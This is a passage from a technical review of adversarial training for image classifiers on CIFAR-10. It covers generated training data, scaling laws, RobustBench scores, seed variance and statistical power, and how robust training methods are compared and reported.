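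In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Li and Spratling found that augmentation can help without weight averaging. They distinguished how varied the altered images are from how hard they are to classify. More variety improved both clean and robust accuracy. Making the images harder improved robustness and somewhat lowered clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point it lowered both. The 2020 work tested only a few fixed kinds of augmentation, so it could easily have missed a good combination.

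### Generated images

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) and *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used images generated this way for adversarial training. The diffusion model can learn from the CIFAR-10 training images alone, so this method needs no additional photographs.

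Generated images probably help by reducing overfitting, even though the generator learned only from data that the classifier could also have used. A classifier that sees the same 50,000 photographs 200 times can memorize their details, but it is much less able to memorize millions of images that it sees only a few times each.

Some generated images are more useful than others. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* sorted six million generated images by how easily a separate network could tell them from real ones, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus each group in turn. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between groups, and the most realistic images gave the best results.

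Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in 2023 and trained for much longer. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list Wang's results next to a network trained without generated images. An epoch here means 50,000 images, real or generated:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
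| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million images came with a gain of eight points, even though the network was slightly smaller. Doubling the length of training added only 0.6 points. The next gain of 3.4 points came with both twenty times as many images and three times as much training, so it can't be attributed to the images alone.

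Real images add little once generated images are available. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Its accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.85% with real images only, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with generated images only.

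Generated images also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues added four million of them when adversarially training two pretrained networks, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose by 4.9 points for a ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 points for a ViT-B/16.

The computing time behind generated images is easy to overlook when someone else has already made them. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 can take 30 hours on an A100, while plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on an RTX 4090. Wang's 2,400-epoch run also processes twelve times as many images as an ordinary 200-epoch run.

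#### Other methods gain less when there is more data

Huang and colleagues proposed training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.44 points on WRN-34-10 without generated images, and by 0.55 points on WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images. IKL, a modified form of the divergence used in TRADES, gained 1.88 points in the first setting and 0.44 in the second.

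The networks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop makes sense if these methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which the generated images already do. A method that helps when training on CIFAR-10 alone may therefore help little when training also uses many generated images. Huang's method still raised clean accuracy by 0.73 points with 20 million images.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the number and quality of generated images. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images from several generators. One of the formulas they fitted to the loss on attacked test images is equivalent to

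$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones. A perfect generator would have an FID of 0, and the best one they used had 1.65.

Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them different. With the best generator's FID, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to accuracy, roughly $1.26-0.75L$, which gives 73.7%. The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. (The match is a little lucky, because the line predicts accuracy under PGD-40, which is usually about a point higher.)

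Most of the remaining loss comes from the last term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. From this starting point, doubling the number of images would add about 0.8 points of accuracy, and doubling the number of weights would add about 0.7. Doing both would take four times as much computation.

According to the formula, Wang's WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of training it received, so Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a smaller network, a WRN-82-8, on more images. It had less than a third as many weights and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's network.

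#### The predicted ceiling

With a perfect generator and unlimited computation, the formula gives a maximum of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human-level performance at about 90% too, and calculated that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their best run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

With the best existing generator, the ceiling is only about 84%, so even $10^{30}$ operations wouldn't be enough. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, and a second fitted formula has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling for a perfect generator to about 87%. Although none of these figures is precise, they still imply that current methods would have to become far more efficient before scaling could close the gap.

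Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. They mention that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, but leave this idea for future work. In Bartoldson's formula, quality matters a great deal, since raising the FID from 1.65 to 6.79 lowers the ceiling from 84% to 76%. But generators with different FIDs may also produce images of different difficulty, so the effects of quality and difficulty are hard to separate.

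#### Attacked images that people misclassify

Some test images may be impossible to classify correctly after an attack. AutoAttack caused Bartoldson's best network to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team each labelled the attacked versions of these images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the correct class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, about 28% of the network's errors, were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had led the network and most of the people to the same wrong class.

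Assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling in the first scaling law. This agreement is weak evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling, because there were only three participants and the ceiling shifts by three points between formulas.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected score is probably too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. Every exclusion therefore raised the score, but some of the images the network classified correctly may also be invalid.

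### Are generated images too similar to the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated data inflates robust accuracy. A generator that produces a huge number of images will produce some that closely resemble test images, so the classifier effectively trains on near-duplicates of the images that will be used to test it. They report that:

- generated sets resemble the test images more than the original training set does
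- the test images that benefit most have the highest similarity scores
- training on a small share of the generated images, such as the most similar 1%, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them

The last result doesn't establish that ordinary scores are inflated. Choosing images by their similarity to the test set uses information about the test set, which normal training with generated images does not. Even a small percentage of the generated images can also be a large number, since 1% of 50 million is 500,000, or 50 for every test image.

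We would also expect the other two results if the improvement were genuine. A good generator produces images like those in CIFAR-10, and a large enough set will contain close matches for almost any new photograph of the same kind. If so, the classifier should be just as robust on photographs outside the test set. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* also suggests that the improvement is genuine, because it selected images for their realism and still found a difference of up to four points. A direct test would compare the gain on the usual test images with the gain on newly collected ones. If the gain were clearly smaller on the new images, Pan and colleagues would be right.

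Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews related evidence from networks with certified robustness, for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Generated images increased certified accuracy by up to eight points in some cases. Weak attacks can't explain those gains, because certified accuracy is based on a proof rather than an attack. Similarity could still explain them, because the certified networks were evaluated on the same kind of benchmark.

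Pan and Yao, who also worked on *Rethinking RobustBench*, banned generated images from their 2026 benchmark partly because of this concern. The ban makes sense even if the concern is mistaken, because differences in data could otherwise hide differences between methods. But the resulting ranking may not hold for recipes that use generated data, where IKL and Huang's method gained much less.

### The best current scores

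The highest AutoAttack accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 75.28%. Bunzel found it at the top of RobustBench in July 2026, although the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries stopped in 2024. As late as October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* still gave Bartoldson's 74% as the best result, overlooking two higher ones:

| Network | Different generated images | Images processed in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
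|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang | 50 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16, Bartoldson | 300 million | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, Wu | 50 million | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 500 million | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The top result comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which uses Bartoldson's network without retraining it. *MeanSparse* adds an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to their channel's average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, and it raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points.

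The operation also has zero gradient wherever it replaces a value. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to using it during training, but it could also obstruct gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack provides some protection against an inflated score, but a gain of this size is still worth testing with an attack designed for the operation.

Wu's transformer has the best score without such an operation, and much higher clean accuracy. Most of the improvement came from longer training, although the paper's title credits the architecture. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller ViT-B/2 scored 71.31%, only 0.62 points more than Wang's WRN-70-16. That was with the TRADES setting $\beta$ tuned for the transformer. At $\beta=5$, the value Wang had found best for Wide ResNets, the lead was 0.29 points. Moving to the larger ViT-L/2 added 0.86 points, and training it for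 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added another 2.80.

The transformer also needed a different optimizer. With Wang's learning-rate settings, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy using SGD, compared with 94.35% using the Lion optimizer. The choice barely affected WRN-28-10, which scored 67.31% with SGD and 67.42% with Lion. Comparing the two models using only SGD would therefore have greatly understated the transformer's performance.

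Comparing the 75.28% result with earlier ones gives a rough estimate of how much data, network size and method each contributed. The WRN-34-10 in Huang's table scored 55.27% without generated images, 20 points lower. Generated images and longer training account for the first 12 points, the gap between that network and the WRN-28-10 at 67.31%. The next 6.4 points, up to Bartoldson's 73.71%, come from larger networks and more images combined. About 3.3 of these are due to network size, according to Bartoldson's formula, which leaves about 3.1 for data and training length. MeanSparse adds the last 1.6.

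By this rough count, generated images and the extra training on them account for about 15 of the 20 points, and larger networks for about three. Changes to the training loss contributed little to the progress after 2019, since Wang, Bartoldson and Wu all used TRADES.

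## How much results vary by chance: seeds, test images and checkpoint choice

Many of the differences between losses, activation functions and amounts of label smoothing are smaller than one point, so some of them could be luck. Chance enters a robust accuracy in four ways:

- The training seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the training attack.
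- The test set is a limited sample of images and may happen to suit one network.
- The test attack makes random choices of its own.
- Researchers may report the best of several checkpoints, runs or settings.

### Training seeds

Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times with plain PGD training. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% and clean accuracy 84.85 ± 1.20%, taking the second number as a standard deviation. The table compares the spread in robust accuracy with results from other studies:

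| Study | Training | Runs | Attack | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Plain PGD | 10 | Strong attacks | 0.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Plain PGD, extra images | 10 | Strong attacks | 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues | Plain PGD | 5 | PGD-100 | 0.18 |
| Wu and colleagues | Annealed self-distillation | 5 | PGD-100 | 0.13 |
| Pan and Yao | Plain PGD | 3 | AutoAttack | 0.08 |
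| Pan and Yao | Plain PGD, weight averaging | 3 | AutoAttack | 0.15 |
| Pan and Yao | FGSM, random start | 3 | AutoAttack | 5.33 |
| Pan and Yao | ELLE | 3 | AutoAttack | 25.27 |

Multi-step training is fairly repeatable. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a spread of 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The spread also depends on the type of attack. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), where the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount, it was 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs.

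A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If results follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from 0.04 to 0.50. Gowal's 0.23, from ten runs, is compatible with a true value from 0.16 to 0.42. These ranges overlap, so the two studies' estimates of how much plain PGD training varies are consistent.

The clean accuracy of Gowal's baseline varied five times as much as its robust accuracy, possibly because of the checkpoint rule. The checkpoint is picked using only robust accuracy, which peaks briefly after a cut in the learning rate, and clean accuracy may differ a lot between the epochs that could be picked. Gowal and colleagues suggest that smoother schedules are less sensitive to which epoch is picked and may give less noisy results. Pan and Yao used a smooth schedule, and the clean accuracy of their plain PGD training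 had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. With a standard deviation of 1.20 points, two runs of the same method can differ by three points in clean accuracy, so a single run is weak evidence that a new method does not reduce clean accuracy.

#### An average that describes none of the runs

ELLE's average of 32.46% over three runs under AutoAttack includes one failed run. None of three numbers can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from their mean, so under PGD-10, where ELLE's result was 50.74 ± 3.46%, every run must have scored between 46.7% and 54.7%. If no run scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, the published AutoAttack mean and standard deviation are possible only if one run scored between about 3% and 5%.

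That run looked almost normal under PGD-10, the attack Pan and Yao used to choose checkpoints, so their checkpoint rule was unlikely to reject it.

### Randomness in the attack

AutoAttack adds almost no noise. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four networks from RobustBench, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.000 to 0.018 points. For the CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255, it was 0.016 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 test images.

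The attack starts from random points, and Square Attack, one of its four component attacks, also chooses its changes at random. But an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it, so one unlucky start rarely changes the result. Software versions made a bigger difference. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Croce and colleagues saw clean accuracy change by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images, between versions of the PyTorch libraries.

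These small spreads apply to networks that always give the same output for the same image. RobustBench excludes networks that make random choices at test time, partly because their decisions can change from one evaluation to the next.

### The test images

A test set estimates how a network would do on new images of the same kind. If the network's true robust accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of the estimate is

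$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is 0.5 points, about twice the spread between Gowal's runs. With 1,000 images, which some studies use to save time, it is 1.6 points.

Both networks are tested on the same images, so a test set with many hard images lowers both scores. Most images are easy for both networks or too hard for both, and only images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't affect the difference between the scores. Treating the scores as independent would give that difference a standard error of 0.7 points, which would make a one-point lead unconvincing.

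Suppose network A correctly classifies 550 attacked images that B gets wrong, and B correctly classifies 450 that A gets wrong. A leads by 100 images, or one point. If the networks were equally robust, each of the 1,000 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$ images, or 0.32 points. A's lead is therefore more than three standard errors instead of 1.4. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, requires a record of which images each network got right, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain.

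Even a clear result from this test only shows that one trained network is better than another. Training both methods again with new seeds could reverse the order.

#### Some of the seed variation comes from the test set

Ten networks could be equally robust on new images and still score differently on a particular test set. Suppose that each training run has an independent, even chance of getting each of 2,000 of the 10,000 test images right. The number of correct images then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000\times0.25}\approx22$, or 0.22 percentage points, which is almost exactly the spread in Gowal's robust accuracy.

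In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found a similar result for ordinary training. When networks were trained to convergence, the variance of their true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their test accuracy. The same ratio would reduce a standard deviation of 0.23 points to about 0.05. After only four epochs, however, the networks did differ in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points in true accuracy.

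The ratio may not hold for adversarial training, because early stopping ends training well before convergence. If it does hold, choosing the best seed would bring almost no benefit on new images.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy between runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.23\approx0.33$ points. Even if the methods are equally good, 5% of such comparisons will show a gap of more than $1.96\times0.33\approx0.64$ points.

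More runs make smaller gains detectable. To have an 80% chance of finding a true gain of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $\sigma=0.23$:

| True gain in points | Runs per method |
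|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 83 |

Under this formula, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula assumes that the standard deviation is already known. Researchers who estimate it from the same runs need slightly more runs, about three per method for a one-point gain and five for a half-point gain. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about two hours, so 21 runs of each of two such methods would take a graphics processor more than three days.

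A few runs are enough to confirm a large gain. Wu and colleagues' self-distillation raised the five-run average accuracy under PGD-100 from 52.6% to 54.91%, a gain of more than 20 times the standard error of the difference. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT and LIET differ by 0.11 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than one standard error, so three runs of each aren't enough to rank them.

For an unstable method such as FGSM with a random start, which has a standard deviation of 5.33 points, detecting a half-point gain would take nearly 1,800 runs per method. The formula also suits such methods badly, because their results fall into separate groups of successful and failed runs. The failure rate is then more informative than the average.

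Repeating training runs reduces only the error due to chance. If Rice and colleagues had trained plain PGD and TRADES ten times each, the difference in weight decay would still have biased every pair of runs in the same direction.

### Reporting the best of several runs

The highest of several results is usually above the average even when nothing distinguishes the runs except luck. For normally distributed results, the expected excess is:

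| Runs | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points, at 0.23 per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.43 |

If a researcher compares the best of ten runs of a new method with one run of the baseline, the new method will appear 0.35 points better on average even if it is no better than the baseline.

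Choosing the best checkpoint by test accuracy inflates a score in the same way, but usually by less than the number of epochs would suggest. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so 200 epochs give far fewer than 200 independent chances at a high score.

#### Trying several settings

Testing several values of a setting also gives chance several opportunities. Gowal and colleagues tried five amounts of label smoothing on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, without extra images:

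| Smoothing | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.80% |
| 0.01 | 50.65% |
| 0.02 | 51.13% |
| 0.05 | 50.91% |
| 0.1 | 50.26% |
| 0.2 | 51.25% |

Testing only a smoothing value of 0.2 would have shown a gain of 0.45 points, while testing only 0.1 would have shown a loss of 0.54. The five results with smoothing average 50.84%, about the same as without it. They vary slightly more than a standard deviation of 0.23 would predict, but the 0.23 is an uncertain estimate. Gowal and colleagues sensibly conclude that the effect is minor and has no clear pattern.

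#### The better of two runs

Because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, Gowal and colleagues train two networks for each setting. They keep the one with the higher PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 validation images and then test it on the full test set. The final score is a fair estimate for the network they kept, because they didn't use the test images to choose it.

The advantage over the ten-run plain baseline would reach 0.13 points only if the better network always scored higher on the validation images, and 1,024 images are too few to ensure that. If one image in five is again a coin toss, those images alone give a validation score a standard deviation of 0.70 points, three times the spread between runs. Choosing a network by its validation score would then be mostly luck and add only about 0.04 points on average.

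#### Settings tuned to one seed

Tuning with a single seed can favor that seed without anyone deliberately choosing the best run. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives an unusually clear example. Certified training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Its goal is high certified accuracy, which is established by proofs instead of attacks.

The paper tuned its settings for MNIST using seed 10, then repeated one method with ten seeds. These are the certified accuracies for two small networks at a limit of 0.3:

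| Dataset and network | Seed 10 | Mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation | Rank of seed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 74.0% | 70.7% | 2.45 | 1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 86.1% | 0.56 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 40.4% | 41.5% | 1.82 | Tied for 7 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 51.3% | 0.86 | 4 |

Seed 10 gave the best result of the ten seeds for both MNIST networks, whose settings were tuned with that seed. It had no consistent advantage on FashionMNIST, which reused the MNIST settings. The main results come from seed 10, so the reported result for the fully connected MNIST network is 3.3 points better than its average over the ten seeds. The paper discloses this and argues that its main conclusions still hold because they rest on larger differences between methods.

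#### Settings tuned on the test images

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested the effect of tuning on the test set, which they describe as common in certified training. For each method, they ran an automatic search over 300 combinations of settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a random fifth of the training images to choose the settings.

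The trade-offs found with validation images were worse in every comparison. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. But the second search may have trained only on the remaining 80% of the images, and having less training data could explain part of the gap.

### Certified accuracy and a spread of 28.9 points

The largest seed effect reported for ordinary networks also concerns certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST with different seeds. For each of the first 100 test images, they gave a verification program five minutes to prove that no perturbation within the limit could change the prediction. They did the same for networks trained to recognize frost in images of Mars:

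| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and all were smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. They concluded that such gains are unconvincing without a measure of uncertainty.

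The call for confidence intervals is reasonable, but the 28.9-point figure is weak evidence about the 11 papers, because Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training and the papers are about methods for improving certified robustness. Results vary much less among networks trained for certification, even at far larger perturbation limits. For one such method, *CTBENCH* (2024) reports certified accuracies on MNIST of 98.31 ± 0.06% at a limit of 0.1 and 93.82 ± 0.21% at 0.3, over three seeds. The ten-seed experiment in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* had standard deviations between 0.56 and 2.45 points.

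Certified accuracy also changes fastest around the perturbation limits used for MNIST. As the limit rises from 0.006 to 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or 14%, in the perturbation a typical network can provably withstand. At a limit where nearly all networks pass or nearly all fail, the same networks would differ much less in certified accuracy.

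Le and Cao emphasize that clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST, about 500 times less. But they stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the clean accuracies close together. The five-minute limit may also add to the spread in certified accuracy, since a robust network can still be hard to verify.

The choice of images doesn't explain the MNIST result. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. For Mars frost the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. Le and Cao take the low values as a warning that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones, but ten networks and 50 images per half are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The lowest value, 0.311, is compatible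 with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8.

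## How robust training methods should be compared and reported

Repeated runs of plain PGD training usually differ by a few tenths of a point, but published scores for it differ by several points. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reported 48.51% under AutoAttack in 2020, Zhao and colleagues 46.37% in their 2024 survey, and Pan and Yao 44.33% in their 2026 benchmark. The last row of the table shows how a new method that scored 48% would compare with each:

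| | Pang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Pan and Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 48.51% | 46.37 ± 0.76% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.52% | 80.55 ± 0.37% | 85.35 ± 0.14% |
| Network | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Learning rate | Cut at epochs 100 and 105 | Cut at epochs 100 and 105 | Rises, then falls smoothly |
| Weight decay | 5e-4 | Not given with the results | 5e-4 |
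| New method at 48% | −0.51 points | +1.63 points | +3.67 points |

A researcher could present the same 48% as a gain of nearly four points or as no gain at all, depending on the baseline. Under equal settings, TRADES beats plain training by only one or two points. The new method would be 2.5 points behind Pan and Yao's version with weight averaging, which scored 50.49%.

The network may explain part of the difference between the first two scores, since PreActResNet-18 applies normalization and activation before each convolution instead of after it. But a second table from Zhao and colleagues uses the same schedule and a network labeled only "ResNet", and there plain training scores 48.77% at its best checkpoint and 48.23% at its last. That table gives the perturbation limit as 8/256. This is only 0.4% smaller than 8/255, which can't account for a gap of 2.4 points, and nothing else in the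 survey's tables explains it.

Pan and Yao's network is less robust than Pang's but has 2.8 points more clean accuracy, a pattern typical of robust overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, which introduced the A3 module, reports almost the same scores for its plain baseline, with 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack. That baseline's schedule left more time for overfitting than Pang's. Overfitting is a less certain explanation for Pan and Yao's score, because they chose their checkpoint on validation images and should have caught an earlier peak in robustness. Their smooth schedule may have had a lower peak, as smooth schedules did in Rice and colleagues' tests.

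### What RobustBench standardizes

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves on every network in RobustBench's adversarial rankings instead of accepting the scores that researchers submit. They use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network. The leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

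The rules exclude three kinds of network:

- those whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero
- those that make random choices at test time
- those that solve an optimization problem for each test image

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. They accept that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for these networks.

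Researchers can choose the architecture, training images, amount of computation and training recipe. The leaderboard lists the architecture and flags extra data, so a reader can compare networks of one type, but it has no columns for epochs or weight decay. The flag can also leave out generated images. In a 2021 version of the CIFAR-10 ranking, the third-place network had trained on such images, but the extra-data column marked it as using no extra data. Only a note under the entry mentioned the images.

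Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas for training robust networks. It ranks networks by robust accuracy, so it can identify the most robust network, but it can't separate the effect of an idea from the effects of the network size, dataset and training time used with it. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020 came from generated images and longer training, but a reader who relied on the ranking alone would credit all of it to the top paper.

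### One recipe for every method

The most direct way to isolate a method's effect is to keep everything else the same. Pan and Yao do this with two configuration files, one that every method shares and one for the method's own settings. If two methods then differ by clearly more than the spread between runs, the schedule, optimizer, network and data can't be the direct cause. This design also takes fairly little compute. By their timings, training all 21 entries once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours on one graphics processor, and three seeds take 52 hours. The design suits readers who plan to use a method with standard settings and no further tuning.

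No shared recipe suits every method equally. A higher weight decay, for example, helped plain training more than TRADES. A shared recipe also doesn't settle how to choose the settings in the second file. Pan's later experiments showed that a penalty strength that works on CIFAR-10 can ruin the same method on CIFAR-100, which would count as a failure of the method in the benchmark.

Repeating the comparison with a second recipe makes it much more informative. Researchers could train both methods with the recipe chosen for the baseline and again with the one chosen for the new method, which takes four runs per seed instead of two. If the new method wins with both recipes, the recipe is unlikely to explain its advantage. If each method wins only with its own recipe, the result gives little evidence about which is better. For example, Pang and colleagues ran both plain training and TRADES at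 two weight decays, and TRADES won at both.

### An equal tuning budget

The alternative is to tune every method with the same number of trial runs, using validation images to choose its settings. Researchers then retrain each method with new seeds and use the test images only once. This measures how well each method can do and avoids handicapping one that needs an unusual learning rate or weight decay.

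Tuning each method with twenty trials takes much more compute than running it once. Twenty trials for each of the 21 entries in Pan and Yao's benchmark would take about two weeks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, where running all 20 entries once takes 80 hours, the same tuning would take more than two months. Twenty trials also wouldn't cover every combination of three weight decays, three learning rates and three amounts of label smoothing, since there are 27.

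An equal tuning budget can mean equal computing time or an equal number of trials. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, PGD training with averaging took 2.7 times as long as the single-step method LIET, so equal computing time would give LIET 2.7 times as many trials. An equal number of trials puts a method with more settings at a disadvantage, because the trials cover a smaller share of its possible combinations. For example, adding two penalty strengths with three values each raises the number of combinations from 27 to 243. That disadvantage is reasonable if the goal is to find an easy-to-use method, but less so if the goal is to find the highest achievable robustness.

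A large hyperparameter search doesn't help if it covers the wrong range. Rice and colleagues' weight-decay sweep, for example, left out the lower values that other papers used. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should continue past that edge.

Teymourian and colleagues combined parts of both designs by adding a search over the rivals' settings to their comparison with fixed settings.

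Researchers with limited compute can tune the shared settings only for plain PGD training and then reuse them for the new method. This favors the baseline, so the result is convincing if the new method still does better. If it does worse, the comparison is inconclusive, because the new method might have needed different settings.

### Copied and retrained baselines

Using a competing method's published score requires no new training and avoids mistakes in reimplementing the method. Its developers also have good reason to train it well. But the score reflects their older training settings and may even describe a different experiment.

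Two tables in Zhao and colleagues' survey give different results for some methods, although both state the same 110-epoch schedule. GradAlign scores 39.29% in one and 44.66% in the other, and FGSM with a random start scores 37.67% and 42.88%. N-FGSM, however, has the same clean, PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy in both. The tables also have many empty cells, which suggests that some results came from other papers. A GradAlign baseline copied from this survey could differ by about five points depending on which table was used.

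A wrong reference accuracy can be hard to notice in a large collection of results. Bunzel, whose VanillaBench compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 appeared to be 21 points more accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-18. The accuracy recorded for the ordinary network was wrong, and correcting it to 93.02% removed the anomaly.

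Retraining solves these problems only if the baseline is trained with good settings. Researchers gain more from improving their own method than from improving the baseline, so a retrained baseline can easily be weaker than a published one. It is therefore useful to compare the retrained baseline with the best published result for the same network and data. If it scores more than about a point lower, seed variation is unlikely to explain the gap, and researchers should find the cause before claiming an improvement.

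### Recent practice

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 can't represent the whole field, but they show how much practice still varies:

| Paper | Training settings | Repeated runs | Results for other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | No weight decay or schedule | None reported | Probably copied in many cases |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, 2026 | Stated | No spread in the main CIFAR results | Recipe matches earlier papers on similar modules |
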